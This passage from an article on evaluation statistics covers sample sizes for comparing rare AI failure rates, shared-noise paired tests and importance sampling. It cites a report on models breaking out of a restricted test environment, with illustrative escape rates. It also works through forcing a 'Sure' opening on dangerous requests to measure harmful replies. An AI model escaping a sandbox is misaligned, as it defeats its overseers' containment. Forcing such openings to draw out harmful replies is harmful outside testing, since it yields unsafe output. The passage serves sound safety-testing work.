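where p0 and p1 are the two rates. This is Miller's sample-size formula for one run per prompt and separate prompts in each arm. The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) while keeping the rate of false alarms at 5%.

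Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely to break out of Anthropic's restricted test environment. Suppose a test of this kind found that a new model broke out in 3.1% of scenarios, a competing model in 3.3% and the new model's predecessor in 39%.

If each scenario were an independent run, about 20 runs per model would be enough to tell 3.1% from 39%, but telling 3.1% from 3.3% would take about 120,000. Without a test of that size, the reasonable conclusion would be that the new model behaves much better than its predecessor and about as well as its competitor.

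Testing both models on the same scenarios would reduce the number of runs needed if they tended to fail on the same ones. In the best case, the competitor would fail on every run where the new model fails. The results would then differ in only 0.2% of pairs, and about 3,900 pairs would be enough. The failures of two different models on long tasks are unlikely to overlap nearly this much, even if both models start from the same noise.

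### What shared noise can do for rare failures

Shared noise can make the estimated difference between two failure rates more precise, but it does not make failures more common. If the unedited model fails once in 10,000 runs, a team will need about 10,000 pairs to see it fail once, however well the noise matches. If neither model fails in 300 pairs, their agreement is little evidence about the edit, because two unrelated models that rarely fail would also agree.

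The benefit of fixed-noise pairs also depends on how much the edit lowers the failure rate. If the rates before and after the edit, p0 and p1, are both small, the variance of the difference within a pair is about p0 + p1 with independent draws. If the edit lowers the rate, the best possible coupling reduces this variance to about p0 − p1.

| Effect of the edit | Independent draws | Best coupling | Fewest pairs needed, compared with independent draws |
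| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removes 10% of failures | 1.9 × p0 | 0.1 × p0 | 5% |
| Removes half | 1.5 × p0 | 0.5 × p0 | 33% |
| Removes 90% | 1.1 × p0 | 0.9 × p0 | 82% |

Sharing noise therefore helps least with edits that remove nearly all failures, which are the edits a safety team most wants. For such an edit, most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of failures the unedited model produces, which sharing noise cannot change.

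Rerunning the edited model only on noise that made the unedited model fail avoids the shortage. But this method misses failures that the edit introduces, as described in the second section, so it cannot measure the edited model's failure rate.

### Making failures more common on purpose

Importance sampling is often a better tool for rare failures. The tester changes the sampling so that failures become more common, and then gives each result a weight to correct for the change:

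weight = probability of the draw in ordinary use / probability of the draw in the test

The average of the weighted results is an unbiased estimate of the true failure rate if the test can produce every failure that ordinary use can.

Suppose a model begins its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" in 1 of every 10,000 runs, and 40% of the replies that begin this way are harmful. If no other replies are harmful, the failure rate is 0.0001 × 0.4, or 0.004%. A tester would need about 2.5 million ordinary runs to estimate this rate with a standard error one-tenth its size.

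The tester could instead make the model begin with "Sure" in half of the runs, leaving the other openings in their usual proportions. Each harmful reply that begins with "Sure" then counts as 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure. About 400 runs give the same precision as the 2.5 million. The tester needs to know the model's probability for "Sure", which can be read from the network's scores if the service provides them.

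The reduction in runs depends on knowing how failures begin. About 200 of the 400 runs begin some other way. Even if none of these is harmful, the harm rate for other openings could be as high as 1.5%, hundreds of times the estimated total harm rate. The test therefore measures one route to harm very precisely but gives little information about routes that nobody thought of.

Weights also become unreliable when the tester alters many draws. A reply's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. Suppose the logarithm of each token's weight varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 1,000 tokens, the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so a reply one standard deviation above the typical value counts 24 times as much as a typical reply. The estimate then depends mostly on a few replies. The tester can avoid this by changing only a few early tokens,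 which works best when those tokens largely determine whether the reply will be harmful.

*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* also uses importance weights, but for training. Its program generates images from ordinary noise and then gives more weight to the ones that contain nudity. This directs training towards failures it has already found, but does not make rare failures easier to find. To measure a very low failure rate, a tester would have to draw from noise that is more likely to cause failures, and know how much more likely that noise is in the test than in ordinary use.
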